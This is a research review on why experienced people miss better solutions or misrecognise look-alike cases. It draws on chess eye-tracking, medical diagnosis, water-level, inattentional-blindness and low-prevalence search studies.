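This experiment is the closest of the three to misrecognition. The weaker specialists treated the third position as another example of the second because of a cue that had always been reliable. But everyone had rejected the plan in the second position only minutes earlier, and no group saw the third position alone, so it is hard to know how much of the difficulty came from that rejection and how much from the position itself.

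### Experts' predictions about other experts

The researchers showed both solutions from the first experiment to 12 other experts (average rating 2231) and asked them how many players at each level would find the shorter mate.

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| International masters | 86% | 50% |
| Masters | 74% | 18% |
| Candidate masters | 59% | 0% |

One of the 12 people who predicted the results told the researchers that "No Master would miss" the shorter solution. The 12 also overestimated success in the second experiment, predicting 97%, 89% and 73% for the three groups, which scored 92%, 69% and 35%.

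Bilalić and colleagues take this as a sign of how unexpected the Einstellung effect is, even to people who are subject to it. Hindsight probably contributed, because the 12 experts had already seen the three-move mate, and a solution tends to look obvious once someone has pointed it out. An investigator who knows what caused an accident has similar hindsight when judging the people involved.

Players who had just missed a solution were no better at recognising that they had missed it. Bilalić and McLeod report that, in the eye-tracking study described next, the researchers told players that the mate they had just found had also been available in the previous position. One player insisted that it must have been a different problem.

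### Where the players looked

When players thought aloud, their comments showed that they were looking for a better solution, but not why they failed to find one. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) therefore recorded the eye movements of candidate masters. One group saw the position with both mates, and another saw a version with only the shorter one. Nobody in the first group found the shorter mate, but everybody in the second did.

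The researchers identified the squares that mattered only for the smothered mate and those that mattered only for the three-move mate. They then measured how long players looked at each set during successive parts of the attempt. Players in the first group said they were searching for alternatives, but they kept looking back at the smothered-mate squares and spent little time on the others. Players in the second group at first divided their attention about equally between the two sets, then concentrated on the three-move-mate squares just before announcing that mate.

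Bilalić and colleagues explain this effect as a self-reinforcing process. Recognising a familiar pattern activates the player's knowledge of it, which directs attention to the parts of the board that fit. Without feeling biased, the player then takes in more information consistent with the first idea and is less likely to notice anything that suggests another.

The distraction can also persist after the familiar solution is gone. Experts who had first struggled with the position containing both mates took an average of 78 seconds to find the shorter one in the second position, about twice the 37 seconds taken by a comparable group that had not seen the first position.

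These data show that where players look is correlated with whether they miss the better solution, but not which causes the other. A player who hasn't thought of the better solution has little reason to look at the squares it involves. Only five players were tracked on the position with both mates, so it is also hard to distinguish a player who cannot look elsewhere from one who looked briefly, found nothing and went back.

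### Does looking explain the failure?

More recent studies have tested the attention account with students and simpler puzzles. Ninomiya, Terai and Miwa (2022), in *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure*, gave students a water-jug task with 50 chances to find a shorter method. The jugs for the practised method were on the right of the screen, and those needed only for the shorter one were on the left. The researchers compared 21 students who found the shorter method with 15 who never did.

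Two trials before their discovery, when they were still using the practised method, the successful students spent 11% of their looking time on the left, compared with an estimated 3% for the unsuccessful students at the same stage. On the first practice trial after learning the method, the two groups had been similar, at 14% and 16%. The unsuccessful students' attention therefore narrowed as they repeated the method, which supports the attention account, although the successful students may already have been growing curious about alternatives.

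*Why do people fail to see simple solutions?* (Blech, Gaschler and Bilalić, 2020) reports an experiment in which people thought aloud while solving the traditional jug problems. When the practised method stopped working, those who got stuck kept trying variations on it. Thinking aloud did not change the size of the effect, which suggests that it probably did not distort the results of the chess experiments, where players also had to talk.

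The main challenge to the idea that a familiar solution keeps people from seeing a better one comes from Pope-Caldwell and Washburn (2022), in *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy*. Their 67 students learned to click on two squares and then a triangle. In half of the later trials, the triangle was visible from the start and students could skip the squares and click on it immediately. Only seven students took this shortcut more than half the time. Yet before going through the longer sequence, students were more likely to look at the triangle's position when the triangle was there than when it was not. They seem to have seen the triangle and still used the sequence they had learned.

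Most students used the shortcut after watching a video that demonstrated it, but 10 of the 34 still did not. The researchers suggest that people do not look for alternatives because they assume a method that worked at first will remain the best one. They think the earlier eye-movement studies could not distinguish failing to see an alternative from failing to look for one.

Two differences between the situations probably matter. The triangle was the most conspicuous thing on the screen and the last step in the learned sequence, so students could look at it without thinking of it as a shortcut. Nobody had told them that a shorter method might exist, whereas the chess players were told to find one. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that a glance at something proves a person has considered it. It also supports the suspicion that people stop searching too soon once they have a working solution.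 An experiment could test this in chess by requiring players to keep searching for two minutes after finding the smothered mate. Many more candidate masters should find the shorter mate if early stopping is the problem, but the extra time should help much less if the first idea controls their attention.

### When the familiar move is a blunder

In most of these positions the familiar solution was good. A five-move mate wins just as surely as a three-move mate, so the players lost nothing that would matter in a tournament and saw no sign that anything was wrong. The same kind of error can do more harm in medicine, where a doctor who mistakes meningitis for flu may delay urgent treatment.

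Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, examined what happens when the familiar move is bad. They tracked the eye movements of 17 experts and 17 novices, who were active club players without ratings. Each person had up to three minutes per position. Four of the 12 positions resembled a well-known checkmate, but a defending piece prevented it. In one of the four, the familiar move was still useful, though inferior to the best move elsewhere on the board. In the other three, it was a blunder that lost pieces or badly weakened White's position.

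When the familiar move was useful, 8 of the 17 experts and 8 of the 17 novices chose it. The other 9 experts found the best move. When the familiar move was a blunder, every expert and most novices avoided it, and both groups gradually looked away from the part of the board involved in that move. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that working out the consequences of a blunder shows a player that the familiar idea has failed, which gives them a reason to search again.

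This limit is encouraging but less firm than it looks. The experiment had only one position with a useful familiar move, and everybody saw it before the three positions where the familiar move was a blunder, so players may have become more suspicious. In one position from the second experiment by Bilalić and colleagues, the familiar move lost the game by force, yet a quarter of the top group and most of the candidate masters missed the best move. How quickly a player can see a bad move's consequences probably matters more than how severe they are.

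Sheridan and Reingold also found that total looking time can exaggerate the effect, because not all of it reflects fixation on the old idea. Experts who had chosen the best move kept returning to the familiar region in short, frequent glances. Some later explained that they had been considering how their new move would affect the pieces there.

### The chess results and the four claims

The position with both mates did contain the smothered mate that players saw, so it is not really a look-alike. They missed the better mate, which makes this a case of the Einstellung effect without misrecognition.

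The second position is the real look-alike. It resembles a smothered mate, but the bishop's new square shows that it is not one. Every master, international master and candidate master who tried it got it right, compared with 63% of Class A players, 13% of Class B and none of Class C. Sheridan and Reingold's positions are also look-alikes, since each suggested a checkmate that did not exist. In the position where the familiar move was useful, two experts and four novices chose that move without ruling out the mate. Those six players are the clearest cases of misrecognition in these studies.

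The first claim, that experts err on look-alikes, has some support, mainly from those two experts and the specialists in the third experiment. The second, that they err more on look-alikes than on typical cases, has less support than the large differences might suggest. Candidate masters went from 0% to 100% when the bishop moved, but the comparison was between positions with and without a tempting solution, not between look-alikes and ordinary positions of equal difficulty.

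The third claim would require strong players to do worse than weaker ones. In these studies, the familiar solution removed much of their advantage but did not reverse it. Bilalić and colleagues also showed the position with both mates to several players weaker than candidate master, and all of them missed the shorter one. In the second experiment, weaker players shown the harder positions with the familiar move available did far worse than the candidate masters. Sheridan and Reingold's study came closest to a reversal, with eight experts and eight novices tied, but the experts' moves were better overall.

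One reason may be that chess players can test an idea by working through the moves. In the second position, an expert who imagines the smothered mate will find that the bishop captures the knight. Klein's fire commanders also checked their ideas by mental simulation, but this check is much more reliable in chess, where the rules are fixed and every piece is visible. A remote operator can't work out a learned policy's next action this way.

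In Sheridan and Reingold's study, players began by looking at the centre of the board. Experts first looked at the region of the false checkmate after an average of 407 milliseconds, compared with 719 for novices. This suggests that experience led experts to the misleading pattern sooner. But the timing of a first glance does not show when a player accepted the idea, and in the three blunder positions every expert went on to reject it.

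## When do more experienced people do worse than less experienced ones?

In the chess experiments, strong players lost much of their advantage when there was a familiar solution, but weaker players never overtook them. A few studies in other fields did find that the more experienced group did worse on the same cases. These studies come from hospital medicine, tax accounting, electronics and word puzzles, and include a well-known experiment with waitresses and bartenders that later researchers could not reproduce. The groups sometimes differed by only a year of experience, and some of the tasks were not part of anyone's job.

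### Second-year residents and look-alike diseases

The most relevant study is *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2010), which compared doctors on look-alike cases within their own specialty. It tested 18 first-year and 18 second-year internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) at a Rotterdam hospital. The researchers wanted to provoke availability bias, the tendency to favour an explanation because it comes to mind easily, for example after a recent similar case.

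The residents first judged the diagnoses in six written cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases, relying on their first impressions. Four of the new cases resembled cases from the first six but had different diagnoses.

| Mean score out of 4 | Cases resembling a recent one | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Second-year residents | 1.55 | 2.19 |
| First-year residents | 2.03 | 1.42 |

The second-years did worse on the look-alikes than on the other cases, whereas the first-years did better on them. As expected, the second-years mistakenly gave a diagnosis from the first phase more often when they had recently seen a similar case of that disease (an average of 1.44 times) than when they had not (0.72 times). This is good evidence that a recent case misled them, and it supports the claim that people with some experience err more on look-alikes than on other cases.

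The evidence for a reversal is weaker. It depends on the second-years scoring lower than the first-years on the look-alikes, 1.55 against 2.03. The researchers found no overall difference between the years but found a significant interaction, meaning that a recent similar case affected the two groups differently. This doesn't establish that the second-years were worse on the look-alikes. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals puts the gap of 0.48 points somewhere between slightly below zero and 1.1, so the data are compatible with a large reversal or with none. The second-years' lead on the other cases was a little more secure, and over all eight cases they did slightly better than the first-years.

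About half of the interaction came from the first-years' improvement, which is hard to explain, because having just seen one disease would not obviously help a doctor identify a different disease that resembles it. If the first-years had scored 1.42 on the look-alikes, as they did on the other cases, the second-years would have been ahead on both kinds of case. But the first-years kept their lead, 2.31 to 2.03, when both groups went through the look-alikes again more deliberately.

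The study also covers a narrow range of experience, only a year or two of residency. Second-year residents are still trainees, so the study can show at most that vulnerability to look-alikes rises early in training, not whether it keeps rising, levels off or falls over the next twenty years.

### Knowing what separates two diseases

Experience brings, among other things, more remembered cases and better knowledge of how diseases differ. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) measured that knowledge directly in 62 residents at the same hospital, with an average of 3.4 years in practice.

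The researchers randomly assigned each resident to one of two sets of cases. One set included viral hepatitis and inflammatory bowel disease, and the other included a heart attack and Wernicke's encephalopathy, a brain disorder. All the residents then diagnosed the same eight new cases, four resembling the diseases in each set. For example, coeliac disease can look like inflammatory bowel disease. Each new case therefore followed a similar-looking disease for some residents but not others, so differences in difficulty between cases could not produce the effect.

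Finally, the residents took a rapid knowledge test. For each disease in the eight cases, they saw 24 findings one at a time and had up to two seconds to decide whether each went with the disease. The researchers scored only the discriminating features, the findings that separate a disease from the usual alternatives, and split the residents into two equal groups by score.

| Misleading diagnoses per resident, out of 4 | After a similar-looking disease | Without one |
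|---|---|---|
| Lower knowledge of discriminating features | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Higher knowledge of discriminating features | 0.35 | 0.52 |

Residents with better knowledge gave far fewer misleading diagnoses after seeing a similar-looking disease than those with less knowledge. Without that exposure, the two groups hardly differed, which suggests that the better-informed residents were not just better at diagnosing these cases in general. The groups had practiced for almost the same time on average (3.5 and 3.3 years) and reported the same amount of experience with the diseases, so time in practice can't explain why one group was misled less often. But few of these residents had much experience, so longer practice could still have an effect.

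The bias was weak in this experiment. Across all the residents, seeing a similar disease raised the number of misleading diagnoses only from 0.56 to 0.66, a difference that could easily be chance. Even in the less knowledgeable group, the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The researchers measured knowledge after the diagnoses, so working through the cases may have affected the test scores. They also did not teach the discriminating features to only one group.

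Still, the result fits the expert in the earlier worked example, who weighted the distinguishing cue heavily. It also suggests why the second-year residents had trouble in the 2010 experiment. Doctors may learn what common diseases look like before they learn how to tell them from similar ones. If so, for part of their training they would readily think of a familiar disease but lack the knowledge to reject it. Researchers could check this by giving the same knowledge test to residents in different years of training.

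Both groups took about 79 seconds per case, so neither misread the look-alikes quickly. Residents spent an average of four seconds longer on a case when they had recently seen a disease that resembled it. Mamede and colleagues interpret the extra time as residents struggling against the misleading diagnosis, though they did not examine how the residents used that time.

### From medical students to senior physicians

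*The effect of prior experience on diagnostic reasoning* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2020) covers a wider range of experience. It compares 32 medical students who had not started clinical training with emergency medicine residents and fully qualified emergency physicians. The paper gives the number of residents as both 34 and 39, and the number of physicians as both 35 and 40.

The researchers chose eight pairs of conditions that doctors often consider together, such as pneumonia and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). For each pair, they wrote an ambiguous case with five findings that pointed to one condition and five to the other. Ten experienced physicians checked that the two diagnoses were about equally likely. The participants first reviewed clear cases of some of the conditions, then diagnosed the ambiguous ones.

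Participants who had just seen pneumonia did not favour that diagnosis, contrary to the idea that recent cases bias diagnosis. The first diagnosis in each pair made up 47% of answers when participants had seen neither condition, and between 36% and 44% when they had seen one of them, whichever it was. This pattern showed no sign of depending on experience.

The researchers then scored the answers again, accepting either diagnosis in the pair. Students were right 73% of the time without a related earlier case and 84% to 94% of the time with one. Residents and senior physicians averaged 98%, and earlier cases made no detectable difference to them. Monteiro and colleagues think that seeing one condition reminded students of the other. Something similar could explain why the first-year residents in Rotterdam did better on look-alikes.

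This is evidence against a general tendency for experienced doctors to repeat the last diagnosis they saw. But it is poor evidence about misrecognition, because both diagnoses fitted the findings and a doctor who chose the recently seen one was not wrong. The written cases also described the findings for both conditions very clearly, which Monteiro and colleagues suspect encouraged experienced doctors to think of both.

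One more case may matter less to someone who already remembers many, as an exemplar model would predict. But in such a model, the danger for an expert comes from familiar cases accumulated over a career, which brief exposure can't reproduce. Experiments on recent cases may therefore understate how easily experts mistake a look-alike for a condition they see every week.

Studies of everyday practice offer little help. Mamede and colleagues cite a slight negative relationship in the medical literature between years of practice and diagnostic accuracy, but it may have nothing to do with recognition, and it isn't specific to atypical cases that resemble familiar ones.

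### Atypical cases among real diagnostic errors

Laboratory cases cannot show how often atypical presentations lead to errors in hospitals. *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine* (Harada, Kawamura and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 papers on atypical presentations and diagnostic error. In one set of published case reports of diagnostic error, 39.8% of the patients had an atypical presentation. In a separate study, atypical presentations played a part in 31.1% of diagnostic errors.

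Such percentages mean little unless we also know how often correctly diagnosed patients have atypical presentations. In a study of 321 patients, reviewers judged the presentation atypical in 64.1% of those with a diagnostic error and 29.4% of those without one, so the odds of an atypical presentation were about four times as high in the error group. In a small experiment with 27 physicians, 35% misdiagnosed an atypical stroke, but none misdiagnosed a typical one.

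An atypical presentation does not necessarily resemble another disease. Most of the definitions that Harada and colleagues collected involve the absence of classic signs, as in a heart attack without chest pain. Such a patient may look like a case of a familiar condition or may simply be puzzling. Only one of the definitions they sorted into patterns included "chameleon features," their term for classic signs of a different disease. Counts of atypical presentations can also leave out look-alikes, since an ordinary case of one disease may resemble another.

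Hindsight may also bias reviewers, who know the correct diagnosis and may judge a case more atypical because the doctor missed it. The figures support the view that doctors are more likely to err on atypical cases, but they do not separate senior from junior doctors, so they provide no evidence that senior doctors do worse.

### New rules for old hands

Changing the rules of a familiar task can also make experience misleading. In 1989, Frensch and Sternberg had expert and novice bridge players compete against a computer under altered rules. According to Bilalić and colleagues, changes to the deep structure of the game troubled experts more than novices, while changes to its appearance troubled novices more.

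This result often appears in lists of cases in which novices beat experts, including one in *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998), which says the bidding procedure was changed. But as Bilalić and colleagues point out, the experts still outperformed the novices in the modified game. The experts' performance dropped more, but from a higher starting level, so this isn't a reversal by the definition used here.

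Wiley describes a 1991 study in which Marchant and colleagues had expert accountants and novices read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions. The experts were less likely than the novices to apply the new information correctly. They had presumably allowed those deductions many times, so a case that qualified under the old rules would have looked routine, even though they had just read about the law that made it different.

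Most of Wiley's other examples concern memory rather than judgement. Doctors diagnose more accurately than trainees but are worse at recalling the exact information they based the diagnosis on. Expert radiologists are worse than novices at recognising normal X-rays they have seen before, though better at remembering abnormal features. These findings show that experts discard details that seem unimportant, and those details could in principle include a discriminating cue. But the radiologists' good memory for abnormal features suggests that they notice departures from the normal pattern, at least when they know what the departures mean.

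### Baseball knowledge and word puzzles

In *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, Wiley (1997) tested the effect of misleading knowledge with puzzles in which people see three words and must find a fourth that forms a phrase with each. Some puzzles began with a word from baseball. The answer to "plate", "broken" and "rest" is "home", as in baseball's home plate. Changing the last word to "shot" makes the answer "glass". The words appeared one at a time, so someone who knew baseball could think of "home" and find that it worked with the second word before discovering that it failed with the third.

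The first experiment involved 24 undergraduates, whom Wiley divided according to a baseball quiz.

| Puzzles solved | No baseball word | Baseball suggests the answer | Baseball suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low baseball knowledge | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| High baseball knowledge | 50% | 38% | 15% |

The people who knew more about baseball did clearly worse on the misleading puzzles. The two groups did equally well on puzzles without a baseball word, so the knowledgeable group was not worse at puzzles in general. The knowledgeable group also gave baseball-related wrong answers on 31% of the misleading puzzles, compared with 11% for the other group, although with so few people that difference was not quite significant.

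In a second experiment with 40 people, the high-knowledge group again did worse on the misleading puzzles, solving 27% compared with the low-knowledge group's 46%. The experiment also included people who had memorised the misleading phrases beforehand. Among them, the low-knowledge group solved only 32%, about the same as the high-knowledge group's 36%. Learning the wrong associations thus gave people who knew little about baseball much the same handicap, which makes it more likely that the associations caused the difference, rather than some other characteristic of people who follow baseball.

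The knowledgeable group were not experts by a demanding standard. A score of 15 out of 45 on the quiz was enough to qualify, and nobody in either experiment scored above 33. They also weren't faster at the misleading puzzles. In the first experiment, they averaged 31 seconds per answer and the others 23, though the difference could be due to chance. These times were measured from when the third word appeared to the final answer, so they don't show which group thought of the wrong word sooner. The knowledgeable group may well have thought of "home" immediately and spent the remaining time trying to think of another answer.

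### Waitresses, bartenders and tilted glasses

The best-known reversal comes from a task in which people draw the surface of the water in a picture of a tilted glass. The surface stays level however far the glass tilts, but many adults draw it sloping.

Hecht and Proffitt (1995), in *The Price of Expertise*, gave the task to 120 people in Munich, 20 in each of six groups. The experienced groups were bartenders and Oktoberfest waitresses, all with at least five years in the job. The comparison groups were bus drivers, housewives, and male and female students. Hecht and Proffitt counted a line as correct if it was within five degrees of horizontal. 32.5% of the waitresses and bartenders met that standard, compared with 52.5% of the bus drivers and housewives.

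Hecht and Proffitt's explanation resembles accounts of misrecognition. Someone carrying a full glass has to watch how close the liquid is to the rim to avoid spilling it. Hecht and Proffitt suggest that years of doing this lead people to judge the surface relative to the glass, even when the question calls for judging it relative to the ground. A tilted glass then shifts their sense of horizontal towards its slope. Some of the waitresses and bartenders refused to believe the correct answer until the experimenter demonstrated it with a real glass.

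The original study already gave reason for caution. Nearly all of the difference came from the men. Eight of the 20 bartenders answered correctly, compared with 15 bus drivers, while the waitresses and housewives were almost level at five and six. Waitresses who had worked longer did make larger errors, but the study had no comparable figures for the bartenders.

Two years later, in *Experience and the Water-Level Task Revisited*, Vasta, Rosenberg and colleagues (1997) found the opposite in North America. Servers and bartenders were more accurate than salespeople and clerical workers, and the groups were more closely matched for gender, age and education than in the earlier study. Both studies had small groups, so they left the question open.

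Tenney, Rochford and colleagues (2026), in *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*, returned to Oktoberfest with a much larger sample. They preregistered their methods and analysis and developed their materials with advice from the original researchers. After exclusions, they compared 200 servers and bartenders with 170 students and bus drivers.

| Correct within five degrees | 1995 | 2026 |
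|---|---|---|
| Servers | 25% | 65% |
| Bartenders | 40% | 43% |
| Bus drivers | 75% | 29% |
| Students | 73% | 54% |

Overall, 59.0% of the experienced group and 51.2% of the inexperienced group answered correctly, a difference that could be due to chance. Their average errors were almost identical, at 9.2 and 9.5 degrees. If the original effect were as large as first reported, a sample of this size would have detected it more than 99% of the time. Limiting the experienced group to people with at least five years' service did not change the conclusion.

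In their replication, Tenney and colleagues recruited only 17 bus drivers with usable answers, so they could not properly repeat the comparison with bartenders that had produced most of the original difference. They also tested both men and women as servers, whereas all the servers in 1995 were women. But the general claim that handling drinks makes people worse at this task has now failed twice, and it is no longer good evidence of a reversal.

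The replication also showed how comparisons between occupations can mislead. The researchers added a second puzzle, unrelated to liquids in glasses, about the path of a canister dropped from an aeroplane. Servers and bartenders did worse on it, with 31% correct against 42%, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for gender, age and education. If they had used only that puzzle and reported only the raw figures, they might have attributed the difference to experience serving drinks.

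### Are these tests of expertise?

Bilalić and colleagues object that the bridge, baseball and water-level studies tested people outside their field of expertise. A bridge player is not an expert in a game with new rules. Someone who knows baseball well may be an expert in a baseball quiz, but not in finding a word that links three others. Waitresses and bartenders are skilled at delivering drinks, not at drawing water levels. On this view, the studies show that knowledge can interfere with a related task, but not that experts are inflexible in their own field.

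The objection is strongest for the word puzzles, because nobody trains to solve them and the third word was chosen so that the answer baseball suggested would not fit. Wiley accepts much of the objection, noting that the study did not test creative problems within a field of expertise. The water-level result would have had the same weakness if it had held up, since a waitress can do her job well without picturing the water's surface from the side.

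The objection would make a reversal impossible by definition, though, if it were applied too widely. Knowledge that usually works does not apply to a look-alike, and if that alone put the case outside a person's expertise, every look-alike would be excluded. A more useful test is whether dealing with the case is part of the person's job. Tax laws change regularly, and accountants have to apply the new ones. Patients with coeliac disease see the same doctors as patients with inflammatory bowel disease. The accountants and the residents were therefore working in their own fields, even though they had a different rule or disease in mind.

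The bridge experiment is harder to classify. Players don't normally face altered rules, but people in many jobs have to keep working after their equipment or procedures change, and the experiment is a reasonable model of that situation. The experts' advantage shrank, but they still did no worse than the less experienced players.

### Finding faults in circuits and engines

Fault finding is also clearly part of a technician's job. In *Expert error in trouble-shooting*, Besnard and Bastien-Toniazzo compared experts and novices on a faulty electronic circuit. They expected that novices might find the cause with fewer tests and avoid fixation errors, where a person keeps an interpretation that no longer fits the evidence. Their data suggested that the novices did perform better, and they attributed the experts' difficulty to how experts organise their knowledge.

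Besnard found related behaviour in car mechanics and similar trades. Besnard and Cacitti (2001), in *Troubleshooting in Mechanics*, say that expert mechanics match symptoms to procedures automatically. This usually works well, but it is rigid, so a mechanic may miss an atypical fault. In earlier work, experts chose rules of thumb based on surface cues, even when those rules had nothing to do with the fault.

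The electronics result is the nearest thing to a reversal in technical work, but it was reported as exploratory, and the number of tests is hard to interpret. An expert who checks the most likely component first will lose time whenever the fault lies elsewhere, without having misrecognised anything. Suppose a circuit has ten components, and one causes 91% of faults while the others cause 1% each. An expert who starts with the usual culprit and then tries the rest in random order needs one test for a common fault and an average of six for a rare one. A novice who tests everything in random order averages 5.5 tests for either. The novice needs slightly fewer tests for rare faults, but the expert averages only about 1.5 across all faults.

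In this example, a sensible strategy adds only half a test, on average, to the expert's search for a rare fault. A much larger disadvantage would suggest fixation, such as repeatedly testing the same part or dismissing a reading that shows it works. To distinguish fixation from a sensible strategy, researchers would need to record the order of the tests and what each person believed after each one.

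Johnson, Feltovich and colleagues developed "garden path" medical cases, in which the early cues point strongly to a wrong diagnosis and the cues that contradict it arrive later. A case might begin with a feverish child during a flu epidemic and mention a stiff neck only near the end. If participants give their current diagnosis after each cue, researchers can see when each person accepts the wrong diagnosis and when, if ever, they abandon it. Comparing experts with novices would show whether experts reach the wrong diagnosis sooner and whether they hold on to it longer.

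### Conditions for a reversal

The clearest reversals, in the tax study and the word puzzles, occurred when past learning suggested a specific wrong answer and people without that learning could find the right one. Most English speakers can think of "glass", and a novice who has just read a tax rule may be able to apply it. Wiley likewise limits the baseball result to tasks simple enough for novices to attempt as fully as experts. No reversal appeared in chess or bridge, where novices lack the skill to take advantage of an expert's mistake.

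Medical diagnosis falls between these. A resident needs considerable knowledge to identify an unusual disease, but even first-years have some of it. The second-years' poor result on look-alikes may be a real reversal early in training, but the evidence is too thin to be sure. Among residents with the same amount of practice, knowing the features that separate similar diseases protected against error, so extra years should be most hazardous when they add familiar cases without teaching those distinctions. The senior emergency physicians showed no harm from a recent case, but they did not face one that pointed to a wrong answer.

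A fault that is new to everyone meets the first condition more easily, because experts have had no chance to learn what distinguishes it from the familiar one. Whether novices do better then depends on the second condition. They might do better if identifying the fault requires only looking carefully at what is visible. If it requires knowing what normal behaviour looks like, they would probably do no better than the experts, and might not realise that anything was wrong.

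## Why do experienced people overlook evidence against their first reading?

A person may stick with a wrong reading despite a discriminating cue, such as the gripper's width in the cup example, because they don't notice the cue or because they notice it and explain it away. Strictly speaking, only explaining it away is misrecognition, since the person gives the cue the wrong meaning. Missing the cue is a failure of attention, and a better understanding of what it means might not have helped.

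### Cues that people do not notice

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something visible while attending to another task. In the best-known demonstration, people count basketball passes in a video, and about half of them miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews 14 papers that looked for the same effect in medical work.

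In a famous 2013 study, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

All 25 people without medical training who did the same task missed the gorilla, while four of the 24 radiologists noticed it. The radiologists also found more nodules. Hults and colleagues think too few people noticed the gorilla to say whether expertise mattered. If expertise made no difference, the chance that all four people who noticed it would be radiologists was about 5%. The study is therefore weak evidence that experts notice more than untrained people, and it provides no evidence that they notice less.

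Williams and colleagues tested whether radiologists overlook medically important abnormalities when searching for something else. Fifty radiologists searched seven chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of the radiologists, 66% failed to report the mass and 30% the lymph nodes. Orenstein's *The Gorilla in the Room* describes a second experiment in which radiologists had to report a broader range of abnormalities. Only 3% then missed the mass and 10% the lymph nodes. Radiologists can evidently recognise these findings easily, so the narrow search task probably caused the misses. Neither years of experience nor the number of chest scans a radiologist read each week predicted who would miss the abnormalities.

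### When experience helps people notice, and when it doesn't

Other studies did find differences, with more experienced people sometimes doing better than less experienced people and sometimes worse. Ho and colleagues showed medical students and anaesthesiologists a video of a simulated patient having abdominal surgery and asked them to report anything abnormal. Besides the usual problems with blood pressure and oxygen, the patient's head moved and a central line (a tube into a large vein) leaked.

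Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of prints matched. The last pair contained a gorilla. Half of each group was shown a small gorilla near the edge of the print. The other half was shown one that covered most of the print but was outlined in thickened ridges, which analysts learn to disregard because thickness depends on how hard the finger pressed.

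| Share who noticed | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla in a lung scan | 0% (untrained people) | 17% (radiologists) |
| Gun on a dashboard in a simulated traffic stop | 42% (police trainees) | 67% (police officers) |
| Disconnected oxygen during a resuscitation | 20% (basic or no training) | 30% (experts) |
| Patient's head movement | 83% (medical students) | 42% (anaesthesiologists) |
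| Leaking central line | 39% (medical students) | 23% (anaesthesiologists) |
| Small gorilla in a fingerprint | 20% (novices) | 30% (analysts) |
| Large gorilla in a fingerprint | 45% (novices) | 10% (analysts) |

Several of these differences could be due to chance, including those for the oxygen, the leaking line and the small gorilla. Experienced people did clearly worse in only two results, those for the head movement and the large gorilla. These reversals were in noticing rather than classification.

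The fingerprint result fits the exemplar model's assumption that attention to one feature comes at the expense of others. The analysts spent about twice as long as the novices on the last pair (108 seconds against 55) and matched prints far more accurately over the whole task (93% correct against 69%), so they were not careless. They seem to have learned to ignore the kind of variation that formed the gorilla. However, the difference between the groups is no longer significant if only people who mentioned the gorilla before the researchers asked about it are counted as noticing it. The analysts were also twice as old as the novices on average, but if age explained the result, they would probably have been worse at noticing the small gorilla too.

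The head movement is harder to interpret because Ho and colleagues recorded only what people reported, so some anaesthesiologists may have seen the movement and decided that it didn't matter. In a larger study using the same two rare events, *Identifying intraoperative events in a simulated laparotomy video*, Mizubuti, E Lima and colleagues (2024) tested 280 anaesthesiologists, who noticed fewer of the rare events than of four common ones, such as low blood pressure. Older participants missed more of the common events than younger ones did. For the rare events there was no consistent relationship with age, although those under 30 did best. If long experience steadily made people miss more rare events, as the students' large advantage over anaesthesiologists might suggest, a sample of this size should have shown some sign of a steady decline with age.

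The comparisons suggest that experience helps when the job has taught people to look for the kind of thing they need to notice, like a gun in a car, and can hurt when it has taught them to ignore it. This is a guess made after the fact from a few mostly small studies. If it is right, an operator who has learned that the gripper's width varies harmlessly would be less likely to notice the width than someone who has learned nothing about grippers.

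### Rare targets

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it seldom appears. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half of the trials, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in one trial in a hundred. In breast screening, only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

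*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether specialists miss more cancers in their normal work because cancer is rare there. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the daily workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 together, so half the cases had cancer. The specialists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in the clinic than in the later session. The two settings differed in other ways, since no patient's care depended on the later session, but the cancers were the same, so the difference can't be explained by some cancers being harder to see.

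Whether this counts as misrecognition depends on the mechanism. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* gives two possibilities. People may stop searching too soon, which is a failure to notice, or they may look at the target but demand more evidence before calling it one, which is a failure to classify. In the random walk described earlier, the counter would start closer to "nothing wrong", so fewer retrieved memories would be needed to reach that answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give a third explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 members of the public. Mind wandering is also a failure to notice, and it might matter less for a specialist reading real patients' scans.

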